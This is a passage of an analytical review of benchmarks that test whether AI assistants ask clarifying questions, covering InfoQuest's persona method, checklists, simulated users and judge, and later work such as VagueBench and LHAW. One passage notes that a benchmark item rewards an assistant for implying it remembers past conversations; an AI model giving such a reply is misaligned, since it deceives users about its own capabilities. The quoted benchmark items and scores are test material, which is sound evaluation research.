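| "Could you help me figure out the right temperature and timing for this?" | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| "How long should I roast this duck?" | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

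The duck question excludes the critic best, but it nearly identifies the sender as the chef. The vague request fits the chef, the chemist and the critic equally well. The temperature message scores highest because it excludes the critic nearly as well as the duck question and balances the chef and the chemist as well as the vague request does. The ranking depends on β. When β is 0, only exclusion counts and the duck question ranks first; when β is 1, the first two messages tie.

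The method is difficult because a message needs content to exclude C, and most content favours either A or B. The temperature message works because chefs and chemists both heat things for a set time at work, and critics don't. If A and B shared no such activity, there might be no message that fits both and excludes C.

A language model could estimate the probabilities. Naous and colleagues trained one, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 conversations to predict what a user will type, given a summary of what the user wants. On conversations from a separate dataset, adding the summary roughly doubled the probability the model gave to the average token of the user's real messages, so the model does use the summary. To test an InfoQuest message, one could compute its probability given a summary of what each persona wants and compare the three results. Naous and colleagues did not train the model on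 personas, so its estimates would first need checking against human judgements.

Even an accurate estimate would cover only the third and fourth requirements, because it would show who might send the message but not whether those people need different answers.

### Two hidden contexts from one message

The model that writes a hidden context receives one persona and the finished message. It produces the goal, the obstacle, five constraints, the checklist and an account of how the user eventually solved the problem. Under its instructions, the obstacle must require clarification, and an assistant should be able to learn the constraints only by asking.

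Because the message comes first, this step can't catch a message that needs no clarifying question. Given a clear request, the model will still invent five hidden constraints. It also works on one persona at a time, so it can't ensure that persona A's best answer differs from persona B's.

In InfoQuest's two contexts for the message about finding people "who understand what I'm going through", both the influencer and the student have little time and money. The influencer has too little time to research platforms and a small advertising budget, as well as concerns about authenticity, brand integrity and engagement figures. The instructions to the model use a limited equipment budget as their example of a constraint, which may have encouraged this overlap. An assistant could allow for a shortage of time and money without asking either user about them.

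The influencer's eventual solution overlaps even more with a generic answer. It includes mental health hashtags, Reddit, certain Facebook groups, carefully chosen collaborations and unpaid growth. GPT-4o-mini's first reply, the list of seven suggestions, recommended hashtags, Reddit and Facebook groups before the assistant had learned anything about the user. That reply contained a good part of the solution, though it didn't address the influencer's concerns about the brand.

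A simple fix would be to write the two hidden contexts together, with a full reply for each user. The message would stay in the dataset only if each reply served the other user badly and a generic reply served both badly.

The opening message can also differ in style from the user's later messages. A model gives each persona three writing habits that should be visible in every message. The student's habits are casual spelling, lots of emojis and a closing "thanks", but the opening message has none of these because the influencer must be able to send it too. The simplest solution is to drop the habits. Rewriting the opening in each user's style would keep them, but a row of emojis might be a clue to who is writing.

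### The published messages

De Oliveira and colleagues list ten of the 500 messages and separately print the message about finding people who understand. They don't explain how they picked the ten, so the proportion with faults can't be used to estimate the proportion in the whole dataset. The list also omits the personas, so a reader can judge whether each message is answerable, ambiguous and natural, but not whether it fits A and B or excludes C.

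**A message the zoning officer could send.** InfoQuest gives all three personas for the message about finding people who understand. Persona C is a zoning and planning officer who enforces building regulations in historic districts. An officer who is going through a divorce or faces angry residents every week could easily send this message.

The choice of personas probably made this hard to avoid. An influencer who posts about mental health and an international student have little in common beyond ordinary human needs, such as the wish to be understood, and the zoning officer has those needs too. De Oliveira and colleagues don't explain how they choose each group of three personas, but a random draw would often produce groups like this one.

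Choosing the personas deliberately would help. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests assistants with varied simulated users, has a model write five personas for each question and describe them on 20 attributes. A program then checks that every pair differs on at least four behavioural attributes, including two at opposite extremes. InfoQuest could require that A and B share an activity but need different results from it, and that C resembles one of them but lacks the need. For this message, C could be another international student who has plenty of close friends, wants more time alone, and so clearly wouldn't send it.

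The message "Do you remember anything about that time we were together?" breaks the second requirement. Unless the assistant has a record of earlier conversations, it shares no past with the user, and the honest reply is to say so. Asking "Which time do you mean?" would be worse, because it implies that the assistant might remember. A benchmark that rewards clarifying questions would therefore reward a small deception here, and a model trained on the example could learn to repeat it.

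Testing the message with the hidden facts supplied would expose the fault, because even an assistant that knew everything about the user would have no memory to offer. The message becomes usable if the user does the remembering and wants help with something the assistant can do, such as writing a speech.

A short overview is a fair reply to "Can you explain the significance of the year 1960?", and a user with a narrower interest can follow up. For a clarifying question to be the best response, the message would need to request something an overview can't provide, such as a choice that depends on the user's purpose. Alternatively, the message could be kept as it is and used as a control where a direct answer is appropriate.

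Six of the ten messages refer to something the user never describes. One asks, "Can you explain to me how to best analyze this sequence of events?" without saying what the events are. Others mention "this delicate balance", "this tricky situation" or "their existing strengths", or say only that the user wants to make "this" more accessible or understand how "this" affects stability. The model may have copied the pattern from the prompt, whose only example of a good message ends in "for this".

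These messages do need a follow-up, but almost any assistant can see what to ask. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), a study of detecting ambiguous questions, had a model write clarifying questions suited to different kinds of ambiguity. When the ambiguity was obvious from the wording, the model wrote generic requests for more context. When noticing the ambiguity took knowledge of the subject, the model offered a choice between specific readings. "Which events?" is a generic request. An assistant could do well on such messages by checking whether "this" refers to anything, without considering who might be writing.

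When the assistant does ask, the simulated user may also have to make up the events. The hidden context has no dedicated place for them, so they are included only if the model that wrote it happened to mention them in the description.

*A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), which trains a small model to ask for clarification, avoids this by starting from a list of things the question could refer to. Its human writers received entity types with real examples from a set of documents. They wrote questions that could be about any example of one type, such as asking for a park's opening hours without naming the park. In InfoQuest, the equivalent would be to decide what "this" refers to for A and for B before writing the message. Another fix is to include the events in the message but leave out the reason for analysing them. The assistant then has to work out that the reason matters, which is a better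 test than whether it notices a missing attachment.

The remaining two messages have no fault this serious. The better one asks for advice on how to "support healthy growth and prevent unwanted changes". An orchard owner or the founder of a young company could send it, and advice for one would be useless to the other. The wording is a little stiff, but the request doesn't depend on a missing attachment. The other message asks how to represent "the evolution of a particular style". A person who wanted help with this would probably name the style, so the phrase reads as if the writer were deliberately hiding it. It would sound more natural to name the style and leave the medium open, as in "How should I show the way Art Deco changed over time?", which either a museum curator or a documentary maker could send.

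The table puts the repairs for the main faults together. All the personas are invented, apart from the influencer and the student.

| Published message | Repaired message | Persona A | Persona B | Persona C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding people who understand | Unchanged | The influencer | The international student | An international student with close friends who wants more time alone |
| "Do you remember anything about that time we were together?" | "Can you help me put into words what our years together meant?" | A widower writing a eulogy | A manager writing a speech for a colleague's retirement | A new employee writing a self-introduction |
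| "Can you explain the significance of the year 1960?" | "Which event from 1960 should I open with?" | A teacher planning a lesson on African independence | A radio presenter planning a show about pop music | A historian writing about the 1840s |
| "Can you explain to me how to best analyze this sequence of events?" | "How should I analyse this: the pump failed at 9:10, the alarm sounded at 9:25 and we shut down at 9:40?" | An engineer who wants to prevent another failure | A plant manager preparing an insurance claim | A caterer who supplies the plant's canteen |

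These versions would need the same tests as the originals. For example, an assistant could answer the question about 1960 by suggesting one event for each of several subjects, and users in a trial might find this good enough.

De Oliveira and colleagues report refining their prompts over several rounds, using a small test set. They don't give the test set's size, describe how they judged the results, or report checking the individual messages that the final prompts produced. Refining a prompt can make faults rarer, but it can't show which of the 500 messages still have them. At one minute per message, a person could read them all in a little over eight hours.

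## What InfoQuest found and what its score measures

An InfoQuest score depends on what the assistant does after the opening message. The message about finding people "who understand what I'm going through" is the best example because de Oliveira and colleagues print both of its hidden contexts. In one, the sender is the influencer, who can't find platforms that suit posts about mental health. In the other, it is the international student, who is looking for friends.

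Each user has five constraints and a checklist of five yes/no items. The table shortens the wording from the first version of de Oliveira and colleagues' paper, from February 2025. The last column gives a plain reading of what each item requires and isn't part of the benchmark.

| User | The assistant must | Constraint covered | What could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer | Ask about current platforms | None | A question |
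| Influencer | Inquire about the desired audience | None | A question |
| Influencer | Consider any budget constraints | Advertising budget | Either |
| Influencer | Suggest ways to keep the brand authentic | Authenticity, brand integrity | A suggestion |
| Influencer | Recommend specific new platforms | None | A suggestion |
| Student | Identify campus resources for socialising | Finding reliable resources | A suggestion |
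| Student | Inquire about the academic schedule | Busy schedule | A question |
| Student | Consider cultural differences when suggesting ways to communicate | Cultural differences | A suggestion |
| Student | Provide budget-friendly solutions | Limited budget | A suggestion |
| Student | Address the language barrier in suggestions | Language barrier | A suggestion |

The student's items match the student's constraints one to one. The influencer's items match less closely, since none covers the lack of time or the concern about engagement figures.

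Only three of the ten items require the assistant to ask a question, probably because the prompt that produces the checklist calls for items on how well the assistant "gathered critical information and provided a good solution". Those are different abilities, and most of the items here test the second.

### The simulated user and the judge

The instructions to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which plays the user, describe a guessing game in which the assistant tries to uncover the constraints with few questions, while the simulated user tries to draw out as many questions as possible. ClariQ's organisers had warned entrants against this kind of game. To prolong the questioning, the simulated user may reveal only one fact per message and answer only one question at a time. If the assistant sends something long or generic that isn't a question, the simulated user should point this out and reveal nothing.

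These rules favour an assistant that asks one short question at a time. An assistant that asks five good questions at once gets one answer, although a person might well answer all five. The number of turns therefore depends partly on how the assistant groups its questions.

The simulated user's instructions also contain the checklist, with updates on which items the assistant has satisfied. While the assistant is making progress, the simulated user's messages should relate vaguely to all the remaining items. After two turns without progress, the simulated user should lead the assistant towards asking about the next remaining item.

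The judge, Selene 1 Mini, is an open model built to evaluate other models' output. When it marks the checklist, it receives the latest exchange and a description of the user, including their goal and constraints, but not the earlier conversation. It therefore can't determine whether advice about saving money is based on something the user said four turns ago or on a guess.

The score accumulates from turn to turn, so the assistant has up to ten chances to satisfy each item, and the judge has up to ten chances to credit it by mistake. Even a fairly accurate judge could therefore inflate the scores. For example, if a hypothetical judge wrongly marked an unmet item as satisfied 5% of the time, and its errors were independent, the assistant would have about a 40% chance of getting undeserved credit for that item over ten turns.

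### Results for models of early 2025

De Oliveira and colleagues ran each model through the benchmark three times. "Thinking" marks versions that write out their reasoning before replying, and "open" marks models whose weights are public.

| Model | Items satisfied, out of 5 | Turns, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 7.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 4.38 | 8.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.24 | 8.28 |
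| Gemini 2.0 Flash (thinking) | 4.24 | 8.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.22 | 8.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.05 | 8.52 |
| Falcon3-7B (open) | 4.03 | 8.60 |
| InternLM2.5-7B (open) | 3.79 | 8.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 3.78 | 8.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (open) | 3.66 | 8.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 3.63 | 9.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (open) | 3.56 | 9.20 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.05 either side for the score and 0.08 for turns, so the two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet are tied, as are the three models below them. The best and worst models differ by less than one checklist item.

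Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the largest models tested, surprisingly finished below Falcon3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that its thinking approach may not suit the task. The other results give this little support, since thinking made no measurable difference to Claude and the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash did well. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have lost points for a more ordinary reason, such as asking several questions at once, but we can't tell from the averages.

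De Oliveira and colleagues also looked at the lowest-scoring 25% of each model's conversations. The ranking was similar, but the gaps were wider, and the models fell into four tiers. The researchers conclude that some users are harder to help than others. That is plausible, but a model's worst conversations would have low scores even if every scenario were equally hard and the differences were luck. Evidence that many models score poorly on the same scenarios would be more convincing. Those scenarios would also be the first to check for faulty opening messages, such as the one asking the assistant to remember "that time we were together".

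De Oliveira and colleagues also looked at the length of each model's best 25% of conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash typically finished these in six turns. The researchers treat five as ideal, with one targeted question for each checklist item.

InfoQuest extended Falcon3's conversations from 10 turns to 30 to test whether ten were too few. The model's score levelled off below the maximum, which suggests that the turn limit was not its main problem. InfoQuest attributes the plateau to Falcon3 losing track of what it has learned, repeating itself and falling back on generic advice. Falcon3 may instead have satisfied the items that suggestions can satisfy and never asked the questions needed for the rest. Both explanations would produce the same plateau, and InfoQuest extended the conversations for only this model.

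### Whether the score measures asking

The most common failure that de Oliveira and colleagues saw was a long generic list in place of a clarifying question. In their example, GPT-4o-mini sends the influencer ten numbered lists containing 72 suggestions and never directly asks a question. It comes closest when it advises the influencer to reflect on the intended audience and adds, "Are they artists, activists, people with specific experiences?"

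GPT-4o-mini is tied for third place on InfoQuest, with an average of 4.22 out of 5. It was also among the best models in the first version of the paper, which tested only mid-sized ones. It should do badly on a test of asking clarifying questions, because it serves as the standard example of a model that doesn't ask them.

The checklists are part of the explanation. On the plain reading in the table above, an assistant that only made suggestions could satisfy three of the influencer's items and four of the student's, an average of 3.5. An assistant that only asked questions could satisfy three and one, an average of 2. If the other checklists resemble these two, InfoQuest rewards advice more than questions.

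All twelve models scored above 3.5, the lowest by only 0.06. They may still have asked questions, because a model that only made suggestions would probably miss some of the items that suggestions can satisfy. But two checklists out of 1,000 are a small sample, and counting how many items in the whole dataset need a question would give a much better estimate.

The judge is instructed to answer no when a response is generic or incomplete, so a strict judge would reject a vague list. But a list can be generic as a whole and still specific about one item. GPT-4o-mini's first reply to the influencer named Reddit, Meetup and Facebook, which is enough to count as recommending specific platforms even though the user had not yet said why they wanted a platform. De Oliveira and colleagues observed that longer messages sometimes addressed several items at once, so some conversations ended in fewer than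 five turns.

**The simulated user reveals parts of its hidden context that the assistant didn't ask about.** In its third reply to GPT-4o-mini's lists, the influencer mentions "the platforms I'm already using". Later messages mention a lack of time, the wish to stay "true to myself", and advice that feels like an attempt to turn the user into "a different brand". The instruction to reveal nothing in response to a generic message conflicts with the instruction to hint at unmet items, and here the simulated user followed the second.

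The hints help the assistant's score. After the influencer mentioned staying true to oneself, GPT-4o-mini replied with eight suggestions about authenticity, which should satisfy the item on keeping the brand authentic. Responding to what the user volunteers is useful, since people do volunteer information when advice doesn't fit their needs, but it is a different skill from noticing that something is missing and asking for it.

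Even with this help, the conversation probably deserves a low score. GPT-4o-mini recommended platforms and gave advice on authenticity, but it never asked which platforms the influencer already used and never mentioned money. A generous judge might count its remark about artists and activists as asking about the audience. That makes two items, or three at most, well below the model's average of 4.22. Either this conversation was unusually bad for GPT-4o-mini or the judge marks more generously than a careful reader would. De Oliveira and colleagues don't print the judge's marks beside the transcript, but they released the logs and marks for all the models they tested, so other researchers can check.

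The turn count has a similar weakness, because an assistant can lower it by asking fewer questions. Suppose an assistant asks the student, "What are you going through?" and learns that they are studying abroad and feel lonely. It then asks how busy their timetable is. In its third message, it suggests free campus events, a language exchange and the international office, and adds a tip about cultural differences. It could satisfy all five items in three turns. A more careful assistant that also asked about money, language and culture before suggesting anything would need six.

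The faster assistant may well be the better one. Free events also suit a student with plenty of money, so asking about the budget might not be worth the student's time. But in that case the score measures general helpfulness, and a high score isn't evidence that the assistant asked for the information it needed.

Two extra runs would show how much this matters. In the first, the assistant would be instructed never to ask questions, which would show how well it can score without them. In the second, the checklist and progress updates would be removed from the simulated user's instructions, so that the simulated user couldn't steer the conversation towards unmet items. If a model's score fell sharply in the second run, the model would have been relying on the simulated user's hints.

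### Who is writing and what they need

The three-persona method deliberately produces a message that either the influencer or the student could send. If the two are equally likely, the assistant is missing one bit of information about who is writing, and it can get that bit by asking one good question. None of the ten checklist items gives the assistant credit for finding out who is writing.

The checklists mostly count details that the persona description leaves out. "An international student studying at Dandini Campus" may or may not be short of money or have a full timetable. Five independent facts, each as likely to be true as false, would carry five bits of information, compared with one bit for the persona. The real figure is lower because the constraints are easy to guess. Most people asked to list an international student's likely difficulties would mention language, culture and money,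 and an assistant could too.

The ambiguity therefore contributes little to the score directly. If the student had opened with "I'm an international student and I'd like to meet people who understand what that's like", the message would no longer fit the influencer, but all five checklist items would still apply and the simulated user could play the same part. Running both versions would show how much of a model's difficulty comes from not knowing who is writing. If the scores were nearly equal, InfoQuest would be a test of how models handle missing detail, and fitting each message to two personas would have added little beyond variety.

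An item such as "Did the assistant establish whether the user wants an audience or friends?" would make the score reflect whether the assistant resolved the ambiguity. The item would be the same for both users, and an assistant could not satisfy it by listing suggestions.

### Reasons for the checklist, and its limits

De Oliveira and colleagues chose yes/no items because these gave the most consistent results in preliminary experiments. They also consider such items easy to verify objectively and less exposed to judge models' biases. An open-ended conversation has no fixed set of correct questions, so scoring it requires something like these items. Five narrow items are also easier to check than a single rating of how well the assistant sought information.

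A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, for example by always crediting a passing mention of free events as "budget-friendly". Some items are also less objective than they look. "Ask about current platforms" is clear enough, but people could disagree about whether an assistant has "considered" cultural differences.

People could check the scores by marking the same conversations. De Oliveira and colleagues list this as future work, along with studying how diverse the simulated users are and how their personality traits affect the results. Until someone makes this comparison, the narrow confidence intervals show only that the scores are repeatable with this judge and this simulated user. The intervals don't account for errors that recur in every run.

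In the limitations section of the later version, De Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the models used for evaluation may affect the results, which they did not mention in the first version. They also note that the open models they tested were only mid-sized. In the first version, they had predicted that larger models would do better overall but not necessarily be better at seeking information. The larger models added later give mixed evidence, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranking first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second to last.

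De Oliveira and colleagues don't report how often each of the twelve models responded to an opening message with a question. This ask rate should be easy to calculate from the released logs, since one run of 1,000 scenarios with twelve models produces 12,000 first replies. InfoQuest also has no control messages that are clear enough to answer without clarification, and the logs can't supply them. Its score therefore wouldn't penalize an assistant that asked a question in response to every message, however clear.

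The closest substitute comes from Su and Cardie, who found that models asked for clarification on at most about 5% of ambiguous factual questions. They tested ten models, including three that InfoQuest also tested: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B. The rate was low even though a reply that gave an answer and also asked a clarifying question counted as asking. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages reduced the rate further.

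On InfoQuest, the same three models satisfied between 3.66 and 4.22 items out of 5. The contrast fits the suspicion that a model can score well on InfoQuest while asking little, but doesn't prove it. The models may have asked much more often on InfoQuest than on the factual questions, because a factual question usually has a likely answer that a model can give at once, while a model told only about a "tricky situation" can do little except ask or be vague.

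### Later work

Two 2026 papers cite InfoQuest and take a different approach to scoring, but neither reports new InfoQuest results. Ta and colleagues call it an important step towards realistic evaluation, but object that it has no defined set of possible intents and no reference strategy, so it can't measure whether a question narrowed down what the user meant. They avoid using a judge model for RegretBench's main score because judge models can be sensitive to the choice of model and the wording of the prompt.

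The other paper, *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026), is by InfoQuest's first author and two colleagues. It replaces the checklist with a direct measure of information gain. A model has to identify one of 40 large cities by asking yes/no questions. A second model answers, and a third removes the cities that the answer rules out. If *N* cities remain, the uncertainty is log₂ *N* bits, so the game starts at 5.32 bits, a question that halves the list gains 1 bit, and general advice gains nothing.

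Reasoning helped a great deal in this game. When the models could see only the conversation and not the list of remaining cities, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B found the city in 94% of games with reasoning on and 8% with it off. It gained an average of 0.41 bits per question with reasoning and 0.17 without. InfoQuest found no such benefit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model it ranked both with and without reasoning.

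The two results don't necessarily conflict. They come from different models, and the city game's instructions require the model to ask questions, so the game tests only how well the model chooses them. A reasoning model could excel at narrowing down a list of cities and still answer an ambiguous request without asking anything.

The city game also shows that a model can obtain information and fail to use it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B gained an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits by the end of a game. The remaining 0.37 bits correspond to fewer than two possible cities, yet the model named the right city in only 8% of games. Pedrozo and colleagues can detect this failure because they record the information gained and the final result separately. InfoQuest's checklist combines them, so a missed item could mean that the assistant never asked or that it asked and ignored the answer.

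## Experiments that withhold known information

InfoQuest's model writes the opening message first and invents the missing facts afterwards. Other researchers start with a complete request, or a question whose answer they know, and hide part of it. They can then check the assistant's questions against the information they hid. They can also give the assistant the complete version to see whether it failed because information was missing or because the task was too hard for it anyway.

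### Shortening a complete request

VagueBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, starts from requests that people sent to a commercial assistant. They illustrate the method with the request "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications". The words "help me" and "summarize" express what they call the intent, which is what the user wants done. The bullet points and the economic focus are details about how to do it. A language model then writes two vaguer versions of the request.

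| Version | Request | What the assistant must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" | Nothing |
| Intent-vague | "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" | That the user wants a summary |
| Fully vague | "Help me work on this article" | The summary, the five bullet points and the economic focus |

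The fully vague version clearly needs a clarifying question. The intent-vague version is less convincing, because a person who wants five bullet points on an article's economic implications almost certainly wants a summary, so writing one is a safe guess. Two annotators thought that nearly all the vague versions needed a question, but they could see the complete request when they judged.

In a good example of this design, the assistant sees only "Palo Alto Japanese food", but the user wants a recommendation for a business dinner near University Avenue, at about $120 a head and preferably in a private room. A list of popular sushi bars would be a poor reply, and the assistant would give a much better one if it first asked a couple of questions.

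Zhang and colleagues began with more than 100,000 requests and kept 4,930. They dropped unsafe messages, greetings, requests that depended on an earlier conversation, and requests with too little detail to remove any. The remaining requests average 1.4 intents and 4.6 details each. The test set has 250 requests, each in three versions. On average, the intent-vague versions keep 77% of the recorded information and the fully vague versions keep 19%.

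VagueBench keeps only complete requests, so the details it removes are ones that the writers had thought to include. The details that people tend to forget may be different, and they can't be identified from complete requests alone.

The simulated user reveals a hidden item only when a question matches it in meaning. A question that covers two items gets both, and one that matches nothing gets a reply such as "no particular preference". An assistant therefore can't obtain hidden facts by sending long lists of advice, as GPT-4o-mini did on InfoQuest, and it loses nothing by combining two questions.

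VagueBench reports the ask rate alongside two other measures. The information acquisition rate is the number of hidden items the assistant recovers per turn, counting only conversations in which it asked something. Coverage compares the final answer with the complete list of intents and details, using

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where the precision P falls when the answer includes unsupported assumptions and the recall R falls when it leaves items out. For example, suppose that an answer reflects three of five items and adds one invented requirement. P is then 3/4, R is 3/5, and F1 is 0.67.

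Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, instructing them only to be a helpful assistant. They then tried to make one, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more clarifying questions.

| Model | Ask rate, complete | Ask rate, intent-vague | Ask rate, fully vague | Coverage, fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | – | 1.6% | 10.8% | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 8.8% | 8.4% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 2.4% | 3.6% | 0.54 |
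| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told it may ask | 42.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained to ask | 5.2% | 88.4% | 91.2% | 0.67 |

Qwen3.5-27B asked clarifying questions much more often when given permission, but it asked about complete requests slightly more often than about intent-vague ones. It could distinguish the two only after training.

Zhang and colleagues say the trained model elicits missing information on over 88% of vague requests, but that figure is the ask rate, which counts any conversation where the model asked a question, even a useless one. The acquisition rate, the number of hidden items recovered per turn, is better evidence that the questions worked. For the trained model, it was 0.76 on intent-vague requests and 0.87 on fully vague ones.

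The training depends on having a record of what is missing. At each point in a conversation, a stronger model that can see the hidden items proposes several questions, and the simulated user answers each one. A question that uncovers something earns

α · min(*n*, *n*ₘₐₓ) + the average of (F1 − λ*L*),

where *n* is the number of items it uncovers, *n*ₘₐₓ is a cap, and α and λ are weights. The average runs over sampled continuations of the conversation, with *L* as their length. A question that uncovers nothing earns the average future value at that point minus λ. The model thus learns from each question separately, instead of from a single score for the whole conversation.

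Asking accounts for only part of the improvement in coverage. On complete requests, where the trained model rarely asked anything, coverage still rose from 0.58 to 0.74, so the model had evidently also learned to write answers that address more of the listed items. Its tendency to ask carried over only partly to AmbigQA, where it asked for clarification on about 16% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1%.

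In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues also describe an analysis of 5,000 real queries from the same assistant. Over half lacked critical information, and models with from 8 billion to more than 120 billion parameters asked about fewer than 11% of those. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they decided which information was critical, so the share of over half is hard to interpret. Herlihy and colleagues estimated a much lower share for a different set of conversations.

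### Choosing which details to remove

Removing a detail makes a fair test only if the detail matters and the assistant can't work it out. *LHAW*, which removes information from long tasks for AI agents, has a language model score each piece of a task for both properties. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used the wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. Each score is 0, 0.5 or 1, and the priority for removal is

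criticality × (1 − guessability).

The name of the file the agent must produce is critical and impossible to guess, so its priority is 1. The name of an input file is just as critical, but the agent might find it by listing the folder, so its priority is 0.5. A detail that any agent would fill in correctly by default has a priority of 0, however critical it is.

These scores are only a model's predictions, so agents then attempt the shortened tasks. For 13 office tasks, the pipeline produced 233 candidates. Agents failed consistently on 146, succeeded in some attempts on 54, and managed without the missing detail on 15. The other 18 had turned into new tasks. More than a third of the removals did not create the essential gap that LHAW was designed to find, even though a model had selected the details.

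Any method that removes information from a request risks creating a new, complete task instead of an ambiguous one, as happened with the 18 new tasks. For example, if a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users, an agent that returns every user has followed the request but fails the check written for the original task. To find these cases, LHAW looks for candidates where every attempt ends in the same unsuccessful state, then uses a judge model to assess whether that state fulfils the shortened request. This rule can miss new tasks that agents complete in different ways, because their attempts won't all end in the same state.

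The same problem probably affects the October 2026 study of deep research agents by Wen and colleagues. One question was about treating bleeding after tonsil surgery with nebulised tranexamic acid. When they removed the mention of surgery, an agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score against the original criteria fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But the remaining question, about using the drug for bleeding, is complete as it stands. The agent answered this broader question reasonably well, and nothing in the wording would have prompted it to ask about tonsils.

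Other removals did not lower the agent's score. Wen and colleagues cut the words "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema with methotrexate, and the agent's answer still got full marks. In a question about purifying biogas, they replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent", and the score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. The agent still mentioned the original materials, along with several alternatives.

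The way a detail is removed also affects how noticeable the gap is. LHAW compared deleting details with replacing them with vague phrases such as "the file". Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of tasks after deletion, but on only 19.2% after vague rewording. A vague phrase may lead an agent to assume it knows which file the user means, whereas a deletion can make it obvious that something is missing. In one spreadsheet task, deleting "horizontally centered" left the instruction "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". No person would write that, and an agent might query it only because it makes no sense.

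Huang and colleagues argue that missing details are hard to detect because they leave no trace in the request, unlike an ambiguous phrase, which contains its competing readings. Deleting a detail clumsily leaves a trace, which makes the test easier than the real situation.

### The gaps people leave

Wen and colleagues decided what to remove from questions by studying what people had left out. Three junior researchers used a deep research agent for two weeks and rewrote their questions whenever the answers disappointed them. This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions, and in 176 of them the final question added information. In those 176 pairs, 45% of the first questions lacked scope, such as a period, place or population; 37% lacked precise technical terms; and 33% lacked preferences about the answer. A model then made the same kinds of cuts to questions from three existing benchmarks,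 and the researchers corrected some of the results by hand.

These gaps are more realistic than VagueBench's because people actually left them in their questions. However, the sample is narrow. The researchers also shared only conversations in which the first answer was unsatisfactory, so the collection excludes questions that were answered well despite a missing detail.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the shortened questions looked natural by having GPT-4o compare them with the researchers' own first attempts and pick out the machine-written ones. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, where chance would give 50%. The result is encouraging, but GPT-4o is not a specialised detector. Specialised detectors in studies by Naous and colleagues and by Gul and colleagues distinguished real users' messages from simulated ones far more reliably, though on longer text.

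Wen and colleagues sorted each agent's response by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no awareness that anything was missing. The table gives the range across the three benchmarks with every applicable kind of detail removed.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
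| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions most often, but when only the scope was missing, it asked in at most 1.7% of runs. This may be because many of the questions without a scope were just broader questions, with nothing visibly missing. If so, "no awareness" is too harsh a label for some of the responses.

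In three of the four kinds of removal, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that showed no awareness of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice only the more serious gaps, which would be harder to fill correctly anyway, so the comparison doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse. An agent can recognise a gap and still fill it badly, but if it states its assumption, the user can see it and object.

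LHAW's agents were much more likely to ask. They had a tool for questioning a simulated user. On a set of tasks that involve choosing and combining software tools, GPT-5.2 used it in 97% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On software repairs, the rates were 81% and 0%. VagueBench's models could also ask questions, but their standard instructions didn't mention this option. An ask rate describes a model in a particular set-up, so the rates from these experiments aren't comparable.

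Asking helped a lot when essential information was missing. On 50 of the tool tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 14% of the time when it could not ask and 76% when it could. It had completed all of these tasks when given full instructions.

LHAW also varied how available the user seemed. In 300 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described the user as sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive who should not be disturbed over minor details. The user's answers raised the average share of subgoals completed by 25.6 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. The agent got about two-thirds of the benefit from fewer than half as many questions, so the questions it dropped were mostly the less useful ones.

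### Building a question around an obscure answer

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds each question from a pair of answers instead of a user's request. Graduate students picked an obscure answer, called the target, and a popular alternative that resembles it, called the distractor. The question mentions only attributes that the two share.

In their example, the target is Hornussen, a Swiss team sport, and the distractor is baseball. The question describes a sport in which the sides alternate between offence and defence, players take turns hitting a very fast projectile, and the other team tries to intercept it. Baseball is the obvious answer. The hidden context is that the projectile is a plastic puck, the hitter uses a long, whip-like rod, and the defenders block the puck with wooden boards.

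The construction follows an explicit procedure. Let F(*A*) be the attributes of the target and F(*B*) those of the distractor.

1. Write the question from F(*A*) ∩ F(*B*), the attributes that both have.
2. Put the target's remaining attributes in the hidden context.
3. Rewrite the question if it has four or more candidate answers, or if someone could answer it without the context.
4. Rewrite the context if the question and context together still allow more than one answer.
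5. Repair either part if other annotators find a fault, and repeat the checks until the question passes.

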